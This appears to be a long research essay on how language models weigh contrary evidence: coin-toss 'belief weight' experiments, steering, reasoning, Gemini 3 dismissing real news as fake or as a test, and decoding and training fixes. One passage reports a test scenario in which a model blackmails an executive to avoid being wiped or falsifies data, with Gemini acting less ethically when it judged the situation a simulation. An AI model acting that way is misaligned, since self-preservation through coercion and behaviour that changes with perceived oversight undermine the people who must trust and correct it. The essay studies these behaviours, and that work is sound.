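DERELAB doesn't treat support as a matter of degree. A conclusion follows, fails or remains undetermined, and a fact counts as weakening only if it moves the conclusion to a worse state. A model that answers "yes" and "weaken" after a defeating fact has therefore made a mistake by the rules of the test. But the instructions don't tell the models that support has no degrees, and they say the rules hold only "generally". A model that used "weaken" in its everyday sense could give both answers without contradicting itself.

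The scoring adds a second difficulty, because the accuracy figures don't distinguish a model that keeps answering "yes" from one that moves to "unknown". When the correct answer is "no", both responses count as errors, even though the second model has revised its belief. GPT-5-mini's figure in the last column suggests that it often chose "unknown". It ended on its first answer in only 2.0 per cent of the cases where the correct answer had changed, which is hard to explain if it had kept answering "yes" after four out of five defeating facts.

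The other part of the benchmark suggests the same. In those conversations, members of a category inherit its properties unless a fact blocks them, and the instructions specify when to answer "no" and when to answer "unknown". GPT-5-mini answered correctly after 99.7 per cent of the defeating facts. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two parts to the greater variety of facts in the first, but clearer instructions in the second may explain some of it.

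GPT-5.1's results are better evidence of a failure to revise. It distinguished defeating facts from harmless ones fairly well, but it was almost never right after the defeating ones. It ended on its first answer in 43.3 per cent of the cases where it should have changed. But in the other kind of puzzle, the inheritance conversations, it was right after 71.2 per cent of defeating facts. A general fault in using evidence should not vary that much between two kinds of logic puzzle.

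### The model's own earlier answer

In each of these conversations the model can see its previous answers, and an earlier "yes" may influence its next answer. Ortega and colleagues described this risk for models that treat their own output as evidence, and Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and colleagues (2026) later measured it in *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence.

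A model first chose an answer, then received advice and chose again. At the second step, the researchers either showed or hid its first answer. EMSNow's *Google study shows LLMs abandon correct answers under pressure* points out that nobody can run this experiment on people, because they can't forget a choice on request. To measure how often models changed their answers by chance, the researchers gave neutral advice and hid the first answer.

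The 2025 preprint of the study, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, reports a strong bias towards the earlier choice in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, all now fairly old. Kumaran and colleagues also found an opposing bias, in which the models gave advice that contradicted their answer more weight than is justified under Bayes' theorem.

In the odds formula, the first bias raises the prior odds, and the second applies an exponent above 1 to opposing advice. A model with both biases could look stubborn in one conversation and too easily swayed in another, and its stubbornness would not come from ignoring evidence.

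*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar effect in six open models. The models were up to 26 per cent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers attributed to a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it was reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

This makes it harder to measure prior odds by asking a model how sure it is. Kumaran's later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), concludes that the confidence a model states in words mostly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. The probabilities it assigns to the words of the answer are a better guide to the evidence and to whether the answer is right.

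### The weight of a belief

Two people can give the same answer based on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and the other has seen 20 heads in 40. If neither knew anything about the coin beforehand, both should give the next toss a 50 per cent chance of heads. If it lands heads, the first should move to 60 per cent and the second to about 51. Before that toss, their beliefs had the same content, a probability of one half, but different weights.

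Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this weight in language models. They start from an ideal observer who considers every possible rate of heads equally likely at first. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, this observer gives heads a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Now suppose that the old tosses contained a proportion π of heads, and that *m* new tosses contain a proportion κ. The updated probability is:

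P(heads) = (1 + *n*π + *m*κ) / (2 + *n* + *m*)

This is a straight-line function of both proportions. Its slope on the old evidence is *a* = *n*/(2 + *n* + *m*), and its slope on the new evidence is *S* = *m*/(2 + *n* + *m*). (This *a* is not the exponent in the odds formula.) Dividing one by the other removes the shared denominator and leaves *n*/*m*, so:

*w* = *m* × *a*/*S* = *n*

For the ideal observer, the weight *w* is simply the number of tosses behind the belief. Researchers can estimate *a* and *S* for a language model by varying the old and new evidence and watching its answers. In this example the old record has 64 tosses and the new one has 16:

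| Old tosses | New tosses | Ideal observer | An imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 heads in 64 | 4 heads in 16 | 45.1% | 40% |
| 32 heads in 64 | 12 heads in 16 | 54.9% | 60% |
| 48 heads in 64 | 4 heads in 16 | 64.6% | 52.5% |

Between the first two rows, the new proportion rises by 0.5 and the ideal observer's answer by 0.098, so *S* is 0.195. Between the first and third rows, the old proportion rises by 0.25 and the answer by 0.195, so *a* is 0.78. The weight is 16 × 0.78/0.195, or 64. The imaginary model has an *S* of 0.4 and an *a* of 0.5, which gives a weight of 20. It has seen 64 tosses but gives them only as much weight as an ideal observer would give 20.

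A high weight can come from how firmly the model holds that particular belief or from a general discount on new evidence. A model that counted every new toss at half strength would hold a belief based on 64 tosses as if it rested on 128. But the same discount would double the weight of every other belief tested against the same new tosses, so it can't explain why two beliefs in one model have very different weights.

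### What 64 tosses are worth

Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. They presented the old evidence either as a record listing every H and T in order or as a summary giving only the totals. Both contain the same information about the coin. They asked for the estimate either as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or as the percentage chance that the next toss would be heads. An ideal observer would give the same number each time, with a weight of 64.

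| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models treated 64 tosses as if there were only 20 to 53 when the tosses were presented as a record, and as if there were anywhere from 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

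Li and colleagues made a more direct comparison using pairs of cases in which a model gave nearly the same estimate after a record and after a summary. They then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran on their own machines, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. The two estimates moved by the same amount only in Qwen3-32B, and only when the question was about the next toss.

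Some of the high weights don't describe a firmly held belief. When Qwen3-235B had read a summary and then 16 new tosses, and was asked about the next 100 tosses, 74 per cent of its answers repeated the summary's proportion unchanged. Most of the others used the new tosses in some way. The weight of 100 is an average over both kinds of answer, so a single reply could look completely rigid or quite reasonable.

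Whether a model revised a belief could even depend on which question it was asked. Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B that a source with a stated track record had given a certain probability of heads. The model kept to that probability whatever the new tosses showed when asked about the next 100 tosses, but when asked about only the next toss, it gave the probability the weight of 54 observations, so new tosses could change its answer.

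Three proprietary models did better, though they answered a slightly different form of the question, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with those above. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, gave a record of 64 tosses a weight of 67 to 72 and a summary a weight of 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon came within six of the correct weight every time. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the record and the summary a weight of 66, but it reasoned before nearly every answer, because users can't switch its reasoning off.

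### Installing an answer by steering

The steering experiments in the last section changed which source a model's answer came from, and the researchers judged them mostly by the answer the model gave next. Li and colleagues tested what happened to a steered answer when more evidence arrived. They calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between records of coin tosses with 75 per cent heads and records with 25 per cent heads. They then added this difference vector to the model's activity once, at the last few positions of a 16-toss record.

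In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the vector changed the prediction for the next toss by roughly as much as a real difference between the records would have. Sixteen new tosses then removed most of this change. At most 12 per cent of it remained in Llama and at most 24 per cent in Qwen, while more than 40 per cent of the difference between real records remained in both. The change persisted when the researchers instead added a passage of the same length about a town library, so its removal was due to the new evidence rather than the extra text.

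Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently from the other two models. When the researchers wrote the vector at 16 positions, it kept 40 per cent of the installed difference after 16 tosses, compared with 29 per cent for real records. Three-quarters of its layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to the earlier text, which may help an installed answer survive. The model is also newer and larger than the other two, so the cause is uncertain.

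In the two smaller models, the vector hardly changed the estimate they gave when asked directly, moving Llama's by at most half a percentage point and Qwen's by at most five. The installed answer is not a belief by the definition used here, because the models did not rely on it when the question changed.

The researchers also tried to give short records more weight without changing their content. They computed the difference between records of 64 tosses and records of 8, and added it to the short records. In Llama, a short record still counted as only 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for a long one. The attempt also failed in Qwen3.8-27B.

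Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep no running count of the evidence behind a belief. Each time a model answers, it re-estimates the belief's content and weight from the text it can see. When the researchers hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from all the text after the record, Llama's prediction kept 34 per cent of its dependence on the record and 29 per cent of its weight. This account would explain why the layout of the text and the wording of the question matter so much, and why a steered answer, which no text supported, was so fragile in the two smaller models.

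### What reasoning changes

If the weight gets lost because the model never adds up the evidence, writing out the totals should restore it. It did for three of the Qwen models. When they reasoned before answering, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a record or a summary. In nearly all the reasoning texts, the models added the old and new counts and calculated a proportion from the total.

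The models then relied on what they had written, even when it was wrong. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that contained 27 and answered 41 per cent instead of 42. Of the 183 reasoning texts from Qwen3.8-27B in which a miscount would change the answer, 179 gave an answer that matched the written count.

Reasoning was less useful when the evidence could not simply be counted. When the model was given a source's claim about the coin and 16 new tosses, it sometimes ignored the source, sometimes combined the claim and the tosses according to the source's accuracy, and sometimes calculated the odds that the source was right. The resulting weight ranged from 3 to 9 tosses, depending on which rule the model happened to use. News reports are usually more like this case than like a list of coin tosses.

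Reasoning also helped Qwen3-32B in DERELAB, where its bias gap fell from 0.67 to 0.01. With reasoning, it labelled fewer defeating facts as weakening, but it also labelled far fewer harmless facts that way, so it had become better at telling the two apart. However, its accuracy after confirming facts fell from 97.6 to 88.1 per cent. Reasoning does not always close the gap, since Sadhu and colleagues class GPT-5-mini as a reasoning model and its gap was also 0.67.

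### Overreacting to evidence

Models with no firm answer may have the opposite problem. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested how models weigh published results in biology. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one kind of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and, as they accumulate, estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true.

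The researchers measured each change in log odds and compared it with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. Every model they tested overreacted on average. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, answering without reasoning, overreacted most, with updates about eight times too large. That would be an exponent of nearly 8 in the odds formula, whereas the second factor requires an exponent below 1. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also overreacted, but less.

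The order of the results mattered slightly, with earlier ones counting for more. Igoe and colleagues measured this bias in decibans. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 56. The most order-sensitive of the versions they had trained for the task showed a bias of one deciban, and letting a model reason reduced the bias by about half a deciban. Not all models favour earlier evidence, though. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the passage that came last had more influence on Llama 2.

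### How far content and openness to evidence come apart

The coin experiments show that a model's answer doesn't determine how much the model will revise it in response to new evidence. The same model can give the same estimate in two cases and then revise it much more in one than in the other. This supports treating the answer and its responsiveness to evidence as distinct properties of a belief.

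These results do not show that openness to evidence is a single setting of the model, as the second factor would be. In Qwen3-32B, a summary had five times the weight of a record under one question and slightly less than the record under the other. A general discount on new evidence could not produce that reversal, and a developer who tried to correct for such a discount would make some of the weights worse.

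In both the coin task and the invented-word task, the model was weighing one part of its context against another, and no false stored claim was involved. The "yes" that GPT-5.1 kept repeating came from text in the conversation and had usually been correct when first given. An outdated claim about Venezuela, by contrast, comes from the weights, and the model has no record of the evidence behind it to reread.

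The false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted by fine-tuning mostly survived argument. Beliefs without supporting text are therefore not always as fragile as the steered answers in the two smaller models, and a single good document may not easily remove them. Reasoning made little difference to the implanted claims in a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, although it greatly helped a model of the same size with coins and invented words. Reasoning can recover evidence that is in the context, but if the weights also supply false supporting details, it may recover those instead.

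Li and colleagues suggest an experiment that would connect the two kinds of belief. Researchers would fine-tune one model on many examples that imply a certain probability and another directly on that probability, until both gave the same answer. They would then show both models the same contrary evidence. If the first model revised its answer more slowly, its weights would have stored both the claim and how well supported it was.

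## Dismissing evidence as fake or hypothetical

A chatbot can read a news report correctly but dismiss it as fake, and so keep the belief that the report contradicts. ChatGPT did this with reports of Maduro's capture. Google's Gemini 3 had done the same a few months earlier with evidence of the current date.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The day before Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it and could not convince it that the year was 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025) quotes his account. Karpathy gave the model articles and images from that year, and it called them all fake. It accused him of making them with generative AI, and cited "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries and tiny details in Google Image Search thumbnails as signs of forgery. Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to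 turn on its search tool. When he turned it on, Gemini searched the web and accepted the date.

*Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (The Hans India, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 also reconsidered the articles and images it had rejected, and told Karpathy that its "internal clock was wrong". The model could therefore revise this belief. Its weights were the same before and after the search, and the search results presumably described the same world as the articles. A general fault in using contrary evidence should have made it reject both. It seems instead to have given much more weight to its own search tool than to the files a user gave it.

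This evidence comes from a single conversation, and Karpathy suspected that he had an early version of the model with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt gave an old date, the model had some evidence for its belief. Mowshowitz also found that Gemini 3 reverses itself quickly, so it may have changed its mind partly because it is easily swayed.

Users had reported similar behaviour in the previous version. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user describes sharing a picture from a security camera, which the model said had the wrong year. He eventually convinced it that he was sending information from 2025, but it still held that the present was April 2024 and explained the difference as time travel. Others on the thread noted that Gemini gave the right date in Google's consumer app, where it can look things up, but not on Google's developer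 site.

### Right answers inside a supposed fiction

A model may treat its evidence as unreal and still give a correct answer. Alice Blair, whose experiments Mowshowitz summarises, asked Gemini 3 to edit her newsletter about recent events in AI. The model's instructions gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, which Google shows users in lightly summarised form, Gemini treated the newsletter as fiction set in the future, partly because it did not think GPT-5 was a real model. It then returned ordinary editing suggestions without mentioning this.

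The behaviour persisted in February 2026, when another user collected examples of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model searched and correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning treated the search results as satire or an alternate reality because they contained 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term. When asked about a broadcast by the vice-president, it concluded that the results were simulated and that someone was testing it, and it counted the correct date in its instructions as support for that conclusion. The user found that the model's final answers were nearly always reasonable.

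These are individual reports, and reasoning texts are an imperfect guide to what produced an answer. If they are roughly accurate, Gemini told the user the truth while keeping the false belief in its reasoning. This is the reverse of the pattern seen in Capgras delusion, in which people profess a false belief but mostly act as if it were untrue. A test that scored only Gemini's answers would not have detected the false belief.

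The hidden assumption could matter more when a model takes actions. Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* examined how a Gemini model interpreted various contrived situations. In one, the model plays a company's AI system that can avoid being wiped only by blackmailing an executive. In others, it is under pressure to falsify data or has a chance to cheat at a guessing game. Gemini took fewer unethical actions than usual when it described the situation in its reasoning as a trap or a safety test, and more when it described it as a puzzle or a simulation. The situations really were artificial, and the study did not establish that the interpretation caused the behaviour. But a model that mistook a real company's records for part of a simulation might falsify them.

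### How a small suspicion limits any amount of evidence

Dismissing every document can be consistent reasoning from a bad assumption. Suppose that a model gives a probability *f* to the possibility that someone has staged its whole context, as a prank or a test. Staging is equally likely whether or not the reported event happened, and staged reports would appear in either case. In a genuine context, the reports would appear with probability *g* if the event happened and *h* if it did not. The likelihood ratio of all the reports together is then:

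likelihood ratio = [*f* + (1 − *f*)*g*] / [*f* + (1 − *f*)*h*]

The numerator can't exceed 1 and the denominator can't be less than *f*, so the ratio can't exceed 1/*f*, however many reports there are. This cap is 20 to 1 if *f* is 5 per cent, and 2 to 1 if *f* is 50 per cent.

Model A, from the earlier example, held a false claim at 99 to 1 and read independent reports that were each 20 times as probable if the claim was false. With *g* at 1, its confidence in the claim would change as follows:

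| Reports read | No suspicion | *f* = 5% | *f* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 98% |
| 3 | 1% | 83% | 98% |
| Any larger number | near 0% | 83% | 98% |

If the model starts with only a 5 per cent probability that the context is staged, it never gives up the claim. Each news report the user pastes in raises that probability, to 47 per cent after the first, 81 after the second and 84 after the third, because staging explains the reports without requiring the event.

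Blair's experiments give a rough idea of how high *f* might be. During a casual coding task, Gemini 3's estimates of the chance that it was in an evaluation ranged from 10 to 65 per cent. Values of *f* in that range would cap the strength of the evidence at between 10 to 1 and about 1.5 to 1. The chance of being tested isn't quite the same as *f*, though, because a test can contain genuine documents.

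This challenges the two-factor account. The model in the table uses evidence exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, but it starts with two bad assumptions, one about the world and one about its context. This resembles the one-factor view that delusions are normal reasoning about something abnormal. Yet a researcher who fitted the earlier formula to the model's answers would find an *a* of 0.78 for the first report and 0.01 for the third, and might well conclude that it had a second factor. Training the model to make fuller use of evidence wouldn't help, because it already makes full use of it.

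The two explanations predict different curves. If *a* is low, each independent report shifts the model's log odds by the same amount, and the model eventually gives up the claim. If the model treats the evidence as possibly staged, the curve flattens even when the reports are independent.

The cap also affects only surprising claims. At an *f* of 5 per cent, good evidence can still overturn any belief held at odds of less than 20 to 1, so a model could readily accept that a footballer had changed clubs but never accept that foreign troops had captured a president. A fault that weakened all evidence by the same fraction would slow both revisions.

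But the calculation doesn't justify everything Gemini did. An *f* of 5 per cent is far too high for a chatbot whose users mostly paste in real articles, and a model in use should expect the date to be later than its training data. Gemini also treated ordinary details as "dead giveaways" of fakery. Karpathy's Wikipedia entries were real, so a consistent reasoner would have found that they looked genuine and concluded only that it couldn't rule out a good forgery. A model that finds a harmless detail suspicious because it already expects a forgery, and then cites that detail as proof of forgery, counts its suspicion twice. A high *f* doesn't explain this fault in evaluating evidence.

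### Why searching worked once and not always

The cap of 1/*f* depends on the assumption that a faker could produce the evidence as easily as the real world could. If staged evidence is only a fraction *r* as likely to appear as genuine evidence, the cap rises to:

1 + (1 − *f*) / (*f* × *r*)

A search tool can raise the cap in this way. Because Gemini chose its own search terms, a prankster could hardly have prepared forged articles for every query. If *f* is 5 per cent and *r* is one-tenth, the cap rises from 20 to 191. That is enough to lower model A's confidence from 99 to 34 per cent and change its answer.

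This would explain why Karpathy's Gemini gave in, but not why the same model later dismissed genuine search results. The model may have suspected different people in the two cases. It had accused Karpathy of tricking it, and a user doesn't control Google's search tool. In February it suspected a test, and whoever builds a test can also fake the tools, so *r* goes back to 1 and searching adds nothing. There are too few cases to confirm this explanation, but researchers could check it by presenting the same articles as a user's files, as search results and as the developer's documents, and measuring where the model's confidence levels off each time.

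### Playing along and believing

When Gemini names Hegseth while treating the news as fiction, it is answering within a frame, much as an actor does. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, worked out how to tell this from belief. They had Llama 3.3 70B speak as historical figures such as Darwin, and chose false claims that the figure would have believed, for example that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They used three tests:

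- A truth probe, like those described earlier, measured how far the claim had moved from the model's average score for false statements, set at 0, towards its average for true ones, set at 1.
- The researchers started a conversation in which the model had already made the claim, then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."
- They asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim.

They compared three kinds of training. The lightest used 300 example answers in character. The second, Open Character Training, works from a written description of the character's outlook and also has the model practice describing itself. The third trains a model on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, which makes it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. For that model, the claims were mostly harmful falsehoods, and the probe figure covers only the ones about historical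 atrocities.

| Training | Shift on the truth probe | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lightly trained model identified itself as the character 98.4 per cent of the time, but when challenged it usually dropped the character's false beliefs, often without leaving the role. It still stood by 64.9 per cent of the claims that were true both in the character's time and now. Models that had only a prompt telling them whom to play stood by the false claims even less often. Probe scores may reflect how plausible a statement sounds as well as whether the model treats it as true, but the results of the different tests broadly agreed. The model more often defended statements with higher probe scores.

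By these standards, Karpathy's Gemini believed that it was 2024, because it defended the date against everything he showed it. Its correct answers in February are harder to classify. If the model was only playing along, it should drop Hegseth's name when challenged, and go back to assuming it is 2024 in a task that doesn't repeat the search results. Nobody seems to have run either test. Outsiders can't apply a truth probe, because Google has not released Gemini's weights.

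The way a model attributes a claim can also indicate whether it believes the claim. Sutradhar and Roger found that when a Qwen model without their additional training went along with a false claim in its instructions, it almost always named the instructions as the source, much as a person might say "according to this story". But this wording is also appropriate for recent events. Models that the researchers had trained to accept claims in the prompt still tended to cite the prompt for claims dated after the training cutoff, because they had no other knowledge of them. "According to the search results" is therefore weak evidence of disbelief, while "in this hypothetical scenario" is much stronger evidence.

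### How often models dismiss real evidence

The best systematic test of newer models, *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), found a more ordinary problem. It used 225 facts that had changed after the models' knowledge cutoffs, such as which club a footballer played for. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with its own web search, then gave Luna and six open-weight setups the same search results for each question. Every prompt included the date. With search, the models correctly answered between 85.8 and 95.4 per cent of the open questions they did not decline. Luna answered 23.3 per cent correctly without search.

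Many of the errors came from answering without opening any search results. When Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had replaced him five months earlier. Across the seven setups that shared search results, answers were outdated 6.4 per cent of the time when the model had opened no page and 1.3 per cent when it cited a page it had opened.

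In a smaller test on 50 sports claims, Gemma 4 31B endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself, but never when the researchers put the page in the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, errors fell from 11 in 47 to 1 in 50. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 errors in 49 to 8. A model with a strong tendency to dismiss evidence as fake would reject text that someone else had put in its prompt, so the Gemma and gpt-oss results show no sign of such a tendency.

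Walters and colleagues examined the internal layers of three of the models in cases where they failed even with the page in context. In Qwen3-8B, the new club initially ranked above the old one in the upper layers, but the old club ranked higher in the last few. This fits the competition between memory and context described earlier, which doesn't require the model to classify the page as fake. However, the readout covered only the two club names, so it could not have detected such a classification.

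The study included no Gemini model, and its facts were mostly unsurprising. People change clubs and companies change chief executives often enough that a model should give the old claim only modest odds, so an *f* of 5 per cent would do little harm. To detect the fault in Karpathy's conversation, researchers would need true events that would have seemed very unlikely before the cutoff. One reason to include Gemini is that Gemini 3 Pro stood out for overriding retrieved evidence in Suzgun and colleagues' news study.

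### Where the suspicion might come from

Blair suggested that Google had trained Gemini 3 so heavily on tests that it came to expect them too often. This is speculative but plausible. In reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards successful outputs, a model practises on many artificial tasks. Assuming that a situation is artificial would usually be right during this training and would become wrong only once the public began using the model.

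A model can express doubts during training about whether its situation is real. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) quotes an output from late in training that expressed suspicion that a long conversation was a test of the model's memory. In contradictory or impossible situations, the model sometimes expressed frustration along with the thought that its surroundings were unrealistic, as in "My trust in reality is fading". In a separate safety test, which was simulated, an email the model had just sent carried a time two hours ahead of the stated clock, and the model raised the possibility that this was a "simulation artifact".

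Other developers' models also identify tests more often than they used to. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports signs of this in 1 to 2 per cent of cases for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. The models differ in other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the training. The figures also include cases where a model correctly identified a test, and a model could become much better at this without mistaking real news for a test more often.

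Text about tests in the training data may also contribute. People who publish tests often add a marker string so that developers can leave the document out of their training data. According to Mowshowitz, Google filters out the contents of the tests but does not search for the string, so articles discussing tests can stay in the training data. It is unknown whether training on them makes a model more suspicious.

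Another proposed cause is training against manipulation. Attackers hide instructions in web pages and emails to take control of a chatbot that reads them, and Google DeepMind describes several layers of defence against this. A model that learned to distrust documents meant to change its behaviour might also distrust documents that would change its beliefs. No published experiment seems to have tested this, and the defences target instructions, which are quite different from reports of events.

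Gemini 3 was also unusually likely to give a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. On a test of factual knowledge that Mowshowitz cites, it did this on 88 per cent of the questions it did not get right. The figure for GPT-5.1 was 51 per cent. A model with this tendency may call a document fake when the evidence is inconclusive. To find out which of these causes matters, Google could show the same genuine news to versions of one model saved at successive points in training, and record when the model starts calling it fake.

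## Training and prompting models to heed evidence, and the cost

Developers can try to make a model use evidence better without changing its stored claims. They can alter how it chooses each word, train it on examples of good belief revision, or give it instructions. All three methods risk over-acceptance, because a model that follows its documents more closely may follow the false ones too.

### Four combinations of memory and context

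A proper test of such a repair needs true and false memories as well as true and false passages. A careful reader would respond to the four combinations like this:

| | The passage is true | The passage is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The memory is true** | Keep the answer | Keep the answer and reject the passage |
| **The memory is false** | Adopt the passage's answer | Accept neither |

Most knowledge-conflict experiments cover only the top right cell. Suppose that a model accepts 60 per cent of true passages that contradict a false memory, and 30 per cent of false passages that contradict a true one. A repair could raise the first figure to 80 per cent in two very different ways:

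| | True passages accepted against false memories | False passages accepted against true memories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| More reliance on the context | 80% | 54% | 26 points |
| Better discrimination | 80% | 15% | 65 points |

In the second row, the model's odds of accepting a passage rise by the same factor, about 2.7, for every passage. The model accepts passages more readily but is no better at judging them. A study that measured only the first column would rate the two repairs as equally good.

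Greater reliance on the context can still be worthwhile. In this example, the model gains 20 points in one kind of case and loses 24 in the other, so the gain outweighs the loss if the first kind is more than 1.2 times as common as the second. That is probably true for a chatbot with a good search engine, but much less likely for one that reads any text strangers paste in.

### Context-aware decoding

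The best-known early method changes only the last step, where the model turns its scores into a word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, ran a model twice for each word, once with the document and once without, and exaggerated the difference:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and zero gives ordinary output. The researchers used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for knowledge conflicts. In their example, Meta's LLaMA reads that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers "Two" when asked how many times the country has won. With invented scores and α = 1, the correction works like this:

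| | Score for "Two" | Score for "Three" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 5.0 | 2.0 | "Two", 95% |
| With the document | 4.0 | 3.5 | "Two", 62% |
| Adjusted | 3.0 | 5.0 | "Three", 88% |

The document had moved the model towards the right answer, but not far enough, so the method doubles the shift. In the odds formula used earlier, this multiplies the exponent *a* by 1 + α, which is 2 here. Model B, which gave evidence only a fifth of its proper weight, would give it two-fifths and favour the truth after two news reports instead of four. But model A already gave evidence its full weight, so it would count every report twice. The method addresses the second factor quite directly, but it applies the same α to good and bad passages.

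Shi and colleagues' results show both effects. With genuine passages, the accuracy of the 30-billion-weight LLaMA rose from 23.8 to 34.0 per cent. When a random name replaced the right answer in the passages, the model's score rose from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent. This second benchmark measures faithfulness to the passage, so the model scored by repeating the false name. Repeating it was over-acceptance in cases where the model had remembered the right answer.

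Context-aware decoding can change an answer even when the model's memory and the passage agree on it. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model had the correct answer, Michael Gambon, in memory, and the passage also named him, but the method produced Richard Harris, the first actor.

For example, suppose the model gives Gambon 99 per cent and Harris 0.1 per cent from memory. The passage mentions the first actor, which raises Harris to 5 per cent and lowers Gambon to 95. With α = 1, the method squares each new probability and divides it by the old one. Gambon gets 0.95²/0.99, or about 0.91, and Harris gets 0.05²/0.001, or 2.5. The method picks Harris because his probability rose fiftyfold, even though it was still only 5 per cent.

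Tao and Agrawal added a gate that decides, word by word, which source to use:

1. If the passage hardly changes the model's predictions, and the model is confident without it, use the prediction from memory.
2. Otherwise, if the model has even a slight preference after reading the passage, use that.
3. Otherwise, use a method similar to context-aware decoding.

The third step supplied only 1 to 2 per cent of the words. Tao and Agrawal tested the gate on three of the four cells in the table above, leaving out the one where both the memory and the passage are false. Adding the gate to context-aware decoding raised average accuracy by 26 to 42 percentage points in three open models.

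Most of that gain came from undoing harm that context-aware decoding had caused. In a smaller comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, misleading passages lowered accuracy from 50 to 29 per cent when the model simply read them, and the gate raised it only to 31. With helpful passages, the model scored 62 per cent with the gate and 64 without it. The gate measures how much a passage changes the model's predictions, which is a poor guide to whether the passage is true, so it can filter out weak distractions but still lets through persuasive falsehoods.

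### Training on contrary passages and on ideal updates

Training can change how much a model generally relies on the text it is given. Longpre and colleagues, who had swapped names in passages to test models, also trained models on the altered passages, with the substituted name as the correct answer. The models then gave their stored answers much less often. But the passage was right by definition in every training example, so the training only increased reliance on the context and didn't teach the models which passages to trust.

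Minder and colleagues trained Llama to use either the passage or its memory, as the user instructs. That is more flexible, but the user has to know in advance which source is right. Training a model to judge this for itself would require a mix of genuine reports that contradict outdated memories and forged reports that contradict correct ones, with the true answer rewarded each time. The forgeries would also need flaws that a reader could detect, because otherwise the model could only memorise the answers.

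Another approach is to train a model in how much to revise its guesses. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in Nature Communications in 2026, Linlu Qiu and colleagues had models recommend flights to a simulated traveller. Over several rounds, the model sees which flight the traveller prefers and must infer the traveller's preferences. The researchers trained models to imitate a program that starts by treating all possible preferences as equally likely, then updates those probabilities using Bayes' theorem.

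Training models to imitate this program worked better than training them on the traveller's actual choices, even though the program often guessed wrong in the early rounds. This may be because those rounds gave too little evidence for anyone to infer the right answer. A model trained on right answers learns to produce them whether or not the evidence supports them, while one trained on the program's guesses learns how much to change its estimate with each piece of evidence. The skill carried over to other recommendation tasks.

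This method is the most likely of those here to improve discrimination, because it teaches a model to make small revisions for weak evidence and large ones for strong evidence. But the travellers' choices were always genuine, and the models had no stored claims about these travellers to give up. The experiment therefore does not show whether the training would help a model that reads a good or bad report about Venezuela.

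### Stating the date and the cutoff

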